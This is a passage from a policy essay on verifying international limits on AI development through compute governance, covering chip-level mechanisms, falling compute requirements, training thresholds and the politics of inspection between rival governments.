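Software can help them a little. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that programs using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, across ten kinds of model. But the operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically measured how the programs perform against someone who is. A 5 per cent error rate could also produce many false alarms if most of the work in the world's data centres is lawful. And a correct result would show only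 that somebody was training a model, not what the model was for.

This uncertainty leaves a gap in Shavit's scheme. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and inspectors have no easy way to tell that work from training. Until they do, Shavit accepts that owners would have to exempt some chips from keeping logs. Inspectors could then vouch only for the chips the owner let them monitor, and a cheat would naturally use the exempt ones. The composite text had the same weakness because it exempted many antibiotics factories from random visits.

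A rule that counted all large-scale computing, whatever its purpose, would narrow the gap and be easier to verify, but it would also restrict climate research that nobody is worried about.

### Which tools exist already

Some of these tools exist and others are only designs. Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms for governing AI hardware and sorted them into four groups: usable now, usable soon with ordinary engineering, in need of research and development, or speculative. Several belong to more than one group, because a simple version may be ready long before a secure one. Ansari then asked which of them would suit national regulation, a deal between two countries, voluntary action by companies, or a treaty with its own inspectors.

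National regulators could begin with tools they already have, such as the usage records that cloud companies keep for billing. But a treaty needs evidence that rival governments will believe, and most of the mechanisms that could supply it are much less mature. The table shows the six mechanisms that Ansari considers the core of treaty verification.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Ansari's rating |
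|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Let inspectors visit data centres and chip factories | Usable now |
| Supply chain controls | Monitor chip factories and restrict their equipment | Partly usable now, the rest soon |
| Metering on the chip | Count the operations a chip performs | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Show that a model came from the declared run | Needs research |
| Sealed guard processor | Record and check what goes in and out of the chip | Needs research |
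| Off-switch on the chip | Stop a chip whose licence has expired | Needs research |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, as Ansari acknowledges, and secret projects may be further along. The ratings also slightly understate how ready verification is. An off-switch enforces a rule rather than verifying compliance, so an agreement could do without one. Physical inspection, which governments can use now, would be enough to count chips. If a treaty limited the size of data centres or the number of chips in them, inspectors could begin with mostly existing methods. They would need the unfinished mechanisms to enforce a limit on individual training runs, which is the kind of limit most threshold proposals would set.

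One useful tool, which is nearly ready, shows roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to coded messages from servers at known locations. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip must be close. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need only a few dozen servers and would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. Inspectors could use it to detect when chips had left their declared site, although a determined government might find a way to relay false replies.

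Mechanisms inside the chip will take much longer. Ansari relies on an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, and puts the total at six to eight years or more. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, the mechanisms would be ready in 2032 to 2034 at the earliest. Governments can require new features in every advanced chip only while a few manufacturers make all of them, and Ansari expects that this leverage may weaken between about 2032 and 2036. Those dates are scenarios more than forecasts, but they leave little time to get the new chips into use.

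The chips would also have to be protected against tampering by the government that owns them. Ansari thinks that requiring them to be tamper-proof is too high a standard, and that it would be enough for tampering to leave marks an inspector could find. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but hardly on thousands. The greater danger is that somebody introduces a hidden flaw during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would share it.

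### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose combining six sources of evidence, so that an agreement would not depend on any single device. Security features in the chips would record what the chips did, taps on the cables between chips would copy the data passing through, and sensors would measure physical signs such as power use. The other three sources are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues believe that each source, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. They expect that cheats could get around the technical sources until much more research is done, while whistleblower programmes need no new technology.

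Inspectors would use the sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre had done from its power use, then compare that with the total for the runs its owner had declared. This resembles the material accounting that nuclear inspectors use for uranium, which Lentzos thought was impossible in biology. The estimate would have to be fairly precise. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10^26 operations spread over a year would take up about 8 per cent of the chips, so inspectors would miss it if their estimate was off by 10 per cent. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often power monitoring falsely detects model training.

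Combining the layers will help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons, as with the combined checks on biological sites. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, which seems right for a power meter and a whistleblower. Whistleblowers and interviews seem less independent, since a government that could frighten its engineers into silence would probably defeat both. A flaw in the chips would not affect a separate power meter, but a host that controlled access to the building might interfere with the chips or the meter.

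Insiders might still be more useful than they were in the Soviet programme, where many scientists believed their work was defensive. Under a compute threshold, an engineer would not need to know what a model was for. The people running 32,000 chips for three months would know roughly how much computing they had done. Their managers could claim to have declared the run, but an inspector could interview the engineers and check their accounts against the declarations.

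## Could AI development become as hard to detect as biological work?

Some AI work is already as hard to detect as work in a biological laboratory. A person who copies a finished model, adapts it or runs it for a few users needs very little space or power. Training the most capable new models still takes tens of thousands of chips or more. But developers need less compute each year to reach any given level of capability, so a much smaller site may soon be able to produce a model that only a huge data centre can produce today. The case for verifying compute depends on dangerous AI having a large footprint, which is a good assumption only for the newest models.

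### How quickly compute needs fall

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of AI performance. Researchers often estimate it by finding newer models that match an older one with less training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses as a point of comparison a 2024 estimate that the compute needed falls 2.83-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guessed that the rate was about tenfold a year and probably between twofold and fiftyfold.

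The run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier took 32,000 H100 chips ninety days. If the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold a year, then after three years it takes

32,000 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 1,200 chips.

These would draw less than two megawatts instead of 45. If chips also became three times faster in the meantime, about 400 would be enough. The table assumes chip speed stays the same and shows how much depends on the yearly rate.

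| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 16,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Threefold | 10,700 | 1,200 | 130 |
| Tenfold | 3,200 | 32 | Fewer than 1 |

The higher rates probably cannot last five years, since a single chip could then replace a data centre, which is hard to believe. They are shaky even as estimates for one year, because companies often keep their training compute secret and models soon get nearly full marks on the tests that researchers use to compare them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold by direct comparison, with a median of about tenfold, and describes the method as quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the rate for developers who are catching up with a level that others have already reached.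 This case applies to a secret programme copying the leaders, but the figure rests on subjective weights for different levels of capability. One commenter thought that 60-fold a year was too high and threefold a year was too low.

Progress may be slower at small, easily hidden sites, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones. Ho describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the same effect with invented numbers, in which a technique saves almost nothing at 10^20 FLOP but cuts the compute needed fourfold at 10^25. Such techniques help less as the run needed for a fixed capability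 shrinks, so the threefold fall in the example might slow down.

Better data may help small developers more than better model designs do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years, or slightly less than twice as efficient each year. That is slower than most other estimates, though the experiments left out everything developers do to a model after its first stage of training. The datasets were public, so small developers could use them as easily as large developers could.

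### OpenAI's loss figures

The newest evidence comes from the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

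This does not mean that compute needs are falling seven times as fast, because developers can lower the loss by using more compute or by using it better, and the loss figures alone do not separate the two. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained a series of larger models on compute it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain of it.

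If OpenAI mainly used more compute, its largest runs have become easier for inspectors to detect, but if it mainly became more efficient, other developers may soon match its older models with fewer chips, which would be harder to detect. Determining which explanation is right would require knowing each model's training compute and, ideally, testing how little compute the new methods need to match an older model's loss.

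The sharp bend in the figures might also be partly a measurement artifact, because OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of its own code. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, raised this possibility, but in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts it.

### Improving a finished model

Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the behavior that led to good results is strengthened. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done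 after pretraining.

The same thing has happened among open models, whose weights anyone can download. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared 19 of them released between January 2025 and July 2026. With pretraining loss held constant, their scores on the same kind of index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points gained by the best open models. Ivanov, who wrote the paper, was not sure that the result would apply to the leading companies' closed models.

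Reinforcement learning uses compute too, so a threshold that counted every stage of training would cover the largest efforts. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with extra training, is much harder to cover. Ansari reports that it typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining. For the 32,000-chip run, that would be fewer than 320 chips for ninety days. So many people also fine-tune models for ordinary reasons that regulators could hardly keep track of them.

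People can also get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, or by having it attempt a problem several times. This run-time compute does not count towards a threshold on training compute. The amount of hardware it requires depends on how many people use the model. Someone with one difficult question can leave a model working for days on a few chips, whereas a company serving millions of customers this way needs large data centres.

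Nobody knows exactly how much of the recent progress came from run-time compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes faster progress after companies introduced models that reason at length, but by then the companies were also using more reinforcement learning. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That test gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

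### Small models and copied weights

Developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the compute. An inspector who looked only at the small model's training run would underestimate the model's capabilities. But somebody has to train the large model first, and inspectors have a good chance of noticing that run. An agreement could count the large model's compute towards the small one's total, although inspectors would need to know which large model the developer had used.

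Biological producers depend on an original in much the same way, since they need a seed culture before they can grow more. Copied weights resemble a culture even more closely, because copying a model takes almost none of the compute used to train it. The largest model in Ivanov's sample had about a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it would fit on a portable drive and in the combined memory of 16 H100s. Ansari notes that nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them. Inspectors could verify the original training run perfectly and still not know who was using the copies.

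Verifying compute can therefore help only before a model's weights spread. An agreement that limited training but let developers publish dangerous models, or guard them carelessly, would soon have to deal with models that are as easy to copy as microbes are to grow.

### Training across many sites

A training run is also harder to detect if its chips are scattered. Developers normally keep chips close together because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but newer methods need far less communication. The chips that trained the model INTELLECT-1 combined their results only once every 38 minutes. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models across continents with up to 10 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as the largest model in Ivanov's sample. It remains unclear whether these methods can scale to the most capable models.

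For now, large AI runs depend on specialised chips from a few manufacturers. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance whom Ansari cites, argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing, so governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. That would be true if large runs could use any computer. Spreading a run over many places does not reduce the number of chips it needs. Satellites and power meters would be less useful against a scattered run, but a register that tracked chips from the factory would still show who had bought 32,000 of them. Baker and colleagues treat finding large scattered collections of chips as a separate task from checking known data centres, and it is probably harder.

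### The frontier keeps growing

While older capabilities become cheaper, developers keep spending more on new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. If that continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today.

Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^26 FLOP. If that figure grew fivefold a year, the largest run in three years would use 125 times as much. Even with chips three times as fast, the developer would need about 1.3 million of them to finish in ninety days, while a developer matching today's model would need only about 400. The most capable systems could therefore remain easy to detect while models that match earlier leading systems fell below any fixed threshold.

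However, the most capable model does not always come from the largest run. According to a 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on improving a smaller model after pretraining. Ho also observed in February 2026 that capabilities had advanced over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Limits on electricity, money or chip production could slow growth in compute further.

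A visible frontier is most useful if governments mainly fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead, because a lead depends on having the best models. It is much less useful if they fear that AI could help a small group make a biological weapon, because a model that can do that still can after other models overtake it. Ho warns that if efficiency improves quickly and the methods spread easily, novices might be able to train such a model soon after the leading companies do. Governments would have better models by then to help them defend against an attack, but they might have to stop every attempt.

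### Are compute thresholds still useful?

Critics made many of these points when governments first adopted thresholds. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing rapidly. Progress since then through reinforcement learning and run-time compute has largely borne out her view of that relationship.

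The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Ansari cites researchers who want to raise the threshold to 10^26 and a writer who considers it obsolete because strong models now need much less compute. Both criticisms can be right, because the largest developers use more compute every year while efficient ones build better models with less. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the efficient models, but lowering it enough to include them would burden many universities and ordinary businesses.

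*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the threshold but having experts revise it regularly. They would lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. The paper does not make tests the main trigger, because a test can detect only the dangers its designers thought of. Compute is an indirect guide to risk, but regulators can know the size of a planned training run before the model exists.

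That is the best argument for thresholds, and it supports using them as an early warning, not as a measure of danger. A company that crossed a threshold would have to submit its model for tests, but staying below it would not certify the model as safe. Revising thresholds regularly would be harder in a treaty than in national law. If every member had to consent to a new figure, as in the Biological Weapons Convention, any government content with the old figure could keep it.

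Pachocki proposes limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Such a limit would go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, because a more efficient training method lowers the loss even without additional compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea and published his company's losses, but objected that the measure does not cover reinforcement learning. Companies held back by a limit on loss might put more effort into reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates that the limit could slow progress by about half at most, if the results for open models apply more widely. Mowshowitz adds that developers divide text into different units, which makes their losses hard to compare.

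Other governments also cannot observe a model's loss from outside, so treaty inspectors would have to run the model on text its developer had not seen. They would need similar access to test for dangerous capabilities. Inspectors would learn more about a model from its loss and these tests than from its training compute, but they would lose the main advantage of compute, which is that outsiders can find and count the chips.

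Baker and colleagues' approach would cover part of the run-time compute, because it includes large-scale use of finished models as well as training.

### Missile silos and laboratories

AI activities differ in how closely they resemble missile silos or biological laboratories. The chip numbers in the table come from the examples above, except in the second row, where the number depends on how many customers a company has.

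| Activity | Approximate chips | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | 32,000 or more | A missile silo |
| Running a model for millions of people | Many thousands | A missile silo |
| Matching a three-year-old frontier model | 1,200 | Neither |
| Fine-tuning a finished model | 320 at most | A laboratory |
| Running a copied model for a few people | 16 | A laboratory |

The larger a new capability's first training run, the longer the capability stays in the upper part of the table. Suppose inspectors can reliably find any run that uses at least 2,000 chips for ninety days. A capability that first took 32,000 chips would remain detectable for about four years if compute needs fell twofold a year, two and a half years if they fell threefold, and a little over one year if they fell tenfold. If it first took a million chips, it would remain detectable for about nine, six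 or three years at those same rates. If the weights were published or stolen, this period would end at once.

These periods are short compared with the time needed to build a verification system. Meters inside the chips may not be widely used before 2032. If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, matching a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take fewer than 50 by then. The meters would arrive too late for that model, though they could still help governments monitor the largest runs of the 2030s. Ansari thinks even those runs could become hard to detect within a decade if training across many sites continues to improve.

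Scharre and Lamberth found that some arms control agreements worked only until technology or politics changed, but they still considered partial successes valuable. An AI agreement that worked only for a time might also be worth having. If it kept a dangerous capability in a few well-guarded data centres for three years, governments could use that time to prepare for its spread, for instance by requiring companies that sell custom DNA to screen their orders.

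## Would AI companies and governments refuse inspection for the same reasons?

AI companies and governments would have most of the reasons to refuse inspection that drug companies and defence officials had in 2001. They have secrets to protect, a false accusation could hurt them, and they are already arguing over exports. Some of these problems should be easier to solve with computers than with fermenters, because software can check a record without a person reading it. But a government that expects to win the race for advanced AI may refuse inspection even if the technology works well.

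### When no level of access suits both sides

Inspectors who look for violations also learn other things, some of which would help an enemy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors need enough access that they would probably detect cheating, but not so much that their own government would do better to abandon the deal and use what they learned in a war or an arms race. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

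Suppose two rival governments agree to limit their training runs and inspect each other. An unrestricted race is worth 0 to each of them, and keeping the agreement is worth 10, because both save the cost of racing. A government that cheats without getting caught gains 30. If inspectors catch it, the race resumes and it gets 0. If the chance of catching a cheat is *p*, cheating is worth 30 × (1 − *p*) on average. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

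30 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 10, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

More access raises *p* but also exposes more secrets. A government could respect the limit, learn what it can about its rival, then leave the agreement and exploit what it learned. Suppose leaving this way is worth 12*p* if inspections expose few secrets and 20*p* if they expose many. The agreement holds only if cheating and leaving are each worth no more than 10.

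| Chance of catching a cheat | Value of cheating | Value of walking out, few secrets exposed | Value of walking out, many secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| 60% | 12 | 7.2 | 12 |
| 70% | 9 | 8.4 | 14 |
| 80% | 6 | 9.6 | 16 |
| 90% | 3 | 10.8 | 18 |

To deter cheating, inspectors need at least about a 67 per cent chance of catching a cheat. If inspections expose few secrets, the other side will accept a chance of up to about 83 per cent, so an agreement can work. If they expose many, the other side will walk out once the chance exceeds 50 per cent, so no level of access works. A bigger prize for cheating also makes agreement harder. If a secret lead in AI were worth 100 instead of 30, deterrence would require a 90 per cent chance, which means more access than the other side would accept even when few secrets are at stake.

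The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows Coe and Vaynman's model. Only one side can arm in their main version, but they show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both can.

Historical cases suggest that the problem is common. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could see the ships under construction. The powers could not limit armies and air forces without inspections. France wanted them, but Britain feared that they would reveal how small its military stockpiles were.

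In Iraq, the office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq therefore had reason to obstruct inspectors even after it suspended its programmes. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

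### The objections of 2001, applied to AI

Drug companies feared losing valuable strains of bacteria to visitors. An AI developer could lose more in a single theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on a few chips, while a rival with a stolen strain still needs a plant and skilled staff to use it. An inspector might also infer some of a developer's valuable training methods from how it connects and uses its chips.

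However, inspectors at a data centre may not need to see the secret. If the two sides repeated part of a training run on a trusted computer, as Shavit proposed, the inspectors would learn only whether the record was genuine. The verification equipment would also need protection. Baker and colleagues would put taps on the cables between chips, which would make it easier to steal a model, so they want both sides to vet such devices before anyone installs them.

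Governments could raise a similar objection to the biodefence one over military and intelligence work. Inspectors confirming the size of a training run might learn which data centres a country's armed forces depend on, how quickly the country could bring more chips into use, and where its bottlenecks are. But under a compute threshold, secret defence work would not look like a violation merely because of its purpose, as it could in biology.

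One solution is to keep secret work in separate buildings that inspectors do not enter. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this approach, closely monitoring reactors and centrifuge plants but not certain military bases. This would be riskier for AI, because an exempt military data centre with enough chips could carry out the forbidden run itself. The two sides would at least have to limit how many chips went into exempt buildings.

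Companies could also face false accusations if inspectors misread the logs of chip activity, for example by mistaking a climate model for a training run. Coe and Vaynman point out that frequent false alarms make any deal harder to sustain, because a government may be punished even when it complies. In the example above, cheating is worth 9 when inspectors have a 70 per cent chance of catching it. If false alarms ended the agreement 15 per cent of the time, complying would be worth only 8.5, and both governments would do better to cheat.

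An accused AI developer should be able to clear its name more easily than a vaccine maker, by rerunning the disputed computation. This works only if the developer kept the records and can show them safely, so a company with especially sensitive work might still prefer to remain under suspicion.

Export controls are the weakest match. The dispute over refused sales gave Western governments a reason to dislike the 2001 protocol, but inspection of AI chips might make sales possible. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more. Buyers would then have a reason to accept inspectors. But only the seller would do the inspecting, and China has little reason to see that as an arms control agreement.

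### What chip makers and governments have said

The American debate has so far centred on this one-sided kind of check. In May 2025, lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require AI chips to have a way to verify their location before companies export them. The aim was to stop restricted chips from reaching China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

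The Semiconductor Industry Association objected on technical grounds. *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and also warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, answers such arguments by saying that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 and that Nvidia has called software-based location checks feasible.

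Nvidia may have been more positive in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalled the company's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is right, feasibility was not the industry's real difficulty with tracking a chip's location. But tracking is much simpler than verifying what a chip has computed, so the remark is little evidence that a treaty's other requirements are feasible.

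Nvidia's public objection is mainly to remote control of its chips. In August 2025, its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejected any built-in means of disabling a chip remotely, on the grounds that hackers and hostile governments would exploit it. The company supports optional monitoring software that customers know about and agree to. This position does not rule out an inspection treaty, which needs no off-switch. But monitoring that the owner can turn off would not catch a government that wanted to cheat, unless the treaty treated turning it off as a violation.

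The Chinese government has been suspicious of American hardware too. In 2025 its internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with American export rules (CPO Magazine, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*). Nvidia denied the allegation (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). Whether or not the allegation is true, China is unlikely to trust a monitoring system that an American company builds into its chips. Separate devices that both governments have examined would probably be more acceptable.

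Congress has avoided the most intrusive options. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a draft of the Chip Security Act excluded consumer hardware and left closer monitoring of chips for later study. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic on-site audits". In a blog post about the bill, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips. The visits planned in 2001 had the same weakness because they required two weeks' notice.

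By early December 2026 the bill was a candidate for the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had just backed a group of measures on chip sales to China. Support for tracking chips abroad is weak evidence that American politicians would let Chinese inspectors into US data centres.

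Leading AI developers have shown some willingness to disclose technical information. OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' pretraining losses in November 2026, and OpenAI's policy research team supported work on verification in 2023. But a company that chooses which figures to publish controls what outsiders learn, and it would lose some of that control under inspection.

### What nuclear inspections suggest

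Baker's OpenAI-supported study of nuclear arms control gives a fairly hopeful answer to these objections. Baker argues that governments have already accepted inspections that raised similar or worse problems of secrecy and cost, and that enough preparation could reduce the problems of verifying large training runs to that level.

Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all of them have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Governments have also let inspectors work close to secret equipment. Under the New START treaty on long-range missiles, the host country opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

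Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting AI chips would be no higher than what governments accept for nuclear inspections. This holds only if the rules cover large data centres and exempt ordinary computers, and if nobody can use those computers to evade the rules. Governments and companies would also have to keep down the cost of adding security features to chips.

Engineers have to develop affordable ways to check chips without revealing their owners' secrets. Governments also have to set up a limited inspection system early, whose powers they can extend when political support grows. The International Atomic Energy Agency began with research reactors, and governments later agreed to short-notice inspections that they would have considered an unacceptable violation of sovereignty in the agency's early years.

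The technical preparation was still far from complete in 2025. Baker and colleagues listed basic tasks that remained, such as designing suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and building small computing clusters that both sides could guard. They recommended holding trials with willing companies and having independent experts try to defeat the equipment. These tests resemble the field trials that biological inspectors asked for and American drug companies never held.

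The precedent Baker cites for keeping inspection data secret is good but not perfect. The nuclear agency has reported no substantiated leak of inspection data since 1970, despite handling a great deal of it. But the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq shows that a powerful government with a strong motive can use inspections to spy. AI inspections would fall somewhere between these cases, since rival governments would badly want the information but neither would be a defeated country forced to admit inspectors.

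The politics were also easier in the nuclear case. The nuclear agency mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to begin with the countries that lead in AI. Baker acknowledges that governments are probably less willing to pay for AI verification because they consider the danger a lower priority. A serious accident can't be counted on, but it could change that, as the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme did for the nuclear agency.

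### How better monitoring can backfire

Baker expects technical progress to make inspection more acceptable, but Daley argues that it could also make it less acceptable. Daley imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Both would keep building better models and would want only to avoid surprises. Companies would keep secure records, and a joint body would compare these with lists of chips and ask for managed access if something looked wrong.

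Even this modest agreement would reveal a lot. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory ran experiments, and records of faulty chips might show how reliable a country's computing was. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data to estimate when the next model was due. Rivals could also store the data and examine it years later with more capable AI, so a government deciding what to share would have to guess what that AI could find.

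The government would therefore share less, and inspectors would be less certain that it was complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country would cite this uncertainty to demand stronger proof. Providing that proof would require more access, which would make the first government more afraid of spying. Better analysis would help inspectors learn more from limited data, but it would help spies too. In the example above, it might raise the chance of catching a cheat from 50 to 70 per cent, which is enough to deter cheating. If it also raised the value of stealing the secrets from 6 to 12, the agreement would still fail.

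Scientists cannot settle how much proof is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate. The two governments eventually banned tests everywhere except underground, where they would have needed the inspections. Opponents of a complete ban argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. The argument had technical merit, but this was probably harder to do than they assumed. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every conceivable way of hiding a training run as proof that verification is impossible.

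Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means separating the answer to the inspectors' question from everything else they might learn. A government could check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on, so it would not have to trust them to ignore its secrets. Before the system was used, experts would test how much it leaked when inspectors asked many questions or combined the answers with other data. A panel that both sides trusted would test claims about how a country might cheat, so that demands for more access would rest on evidence.

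In talks on the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. According to Coe and Vaynman, the negotiators instead agreed on closer monitoring of a single production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength. Both governments' fears therefore shrank during the talks, so the cycle Daley describes is not inevitable.

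Filtering would be harder for AI than for a missile sensor, because software changes constantly and a data centre does many kinds of work. Daley calls it conjecture that filterability could withstand a determined government. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but these fall far short of a whole inspection system. Some leakage would remain, and no filter could control what intelligence agencies learned from other sources. Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle but not stop it.

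Verification methods for AI would also take time to develop. Scientists spent two decades preparing the methods later used in the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, and Daley thinks AI cannot wait that long. Speed also matters during inspections, because inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after the developer has copied the model are too late to prevent it.

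### Rivals who do not want to be checked

None of this technology helps if one side does not want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that, for nuclear weapons, both governments have to be open to a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further and argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve.

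In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply the argument to AI. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American companies would have to obey it because American courts enforce treaties. They argue that the United States should move as fast as possible and deny its rivals advanced chips.

The Soviet biological weapons programme showed that the risk of unequal compliance is real. But the United States and the Soviet Union still agreed to the 1987 missile treaty despite their opposed goals. Dodge and Hochberg say the Soviet Union and Russia had a very poor record of keeping such agreements, yet Baker found that 26 years passed before the United States accused Russia of a serious secret violation of the 1987 treaty. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on a kind of verification. They consider chips unsuitable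 for inspection, but they want to control even those already abroad, which would require knowing where the chips are and who uses them.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, rivals could always find a deal that left both better off, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect filterability would then be enough even in a race. But the model treats arming purely as a cost, whereas a government that gives up a training run may also lose profitable products and useful research. The leading country would also want compensation for giving up its advantage, and its rival might have nothing of equal value to offer.

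Daley's agreement avoids the first of these losses, because both countries could continue training as long as they declared their largest runs. The leader would still lose the benefit of surprise. Daley accepts that a government that expected a lasting and decisive lead would have no incentive to take part. He thinks the agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. Dodge and Hochberg's account fits this, since one reason they give for China's interest in AI arms control is that it is behind.
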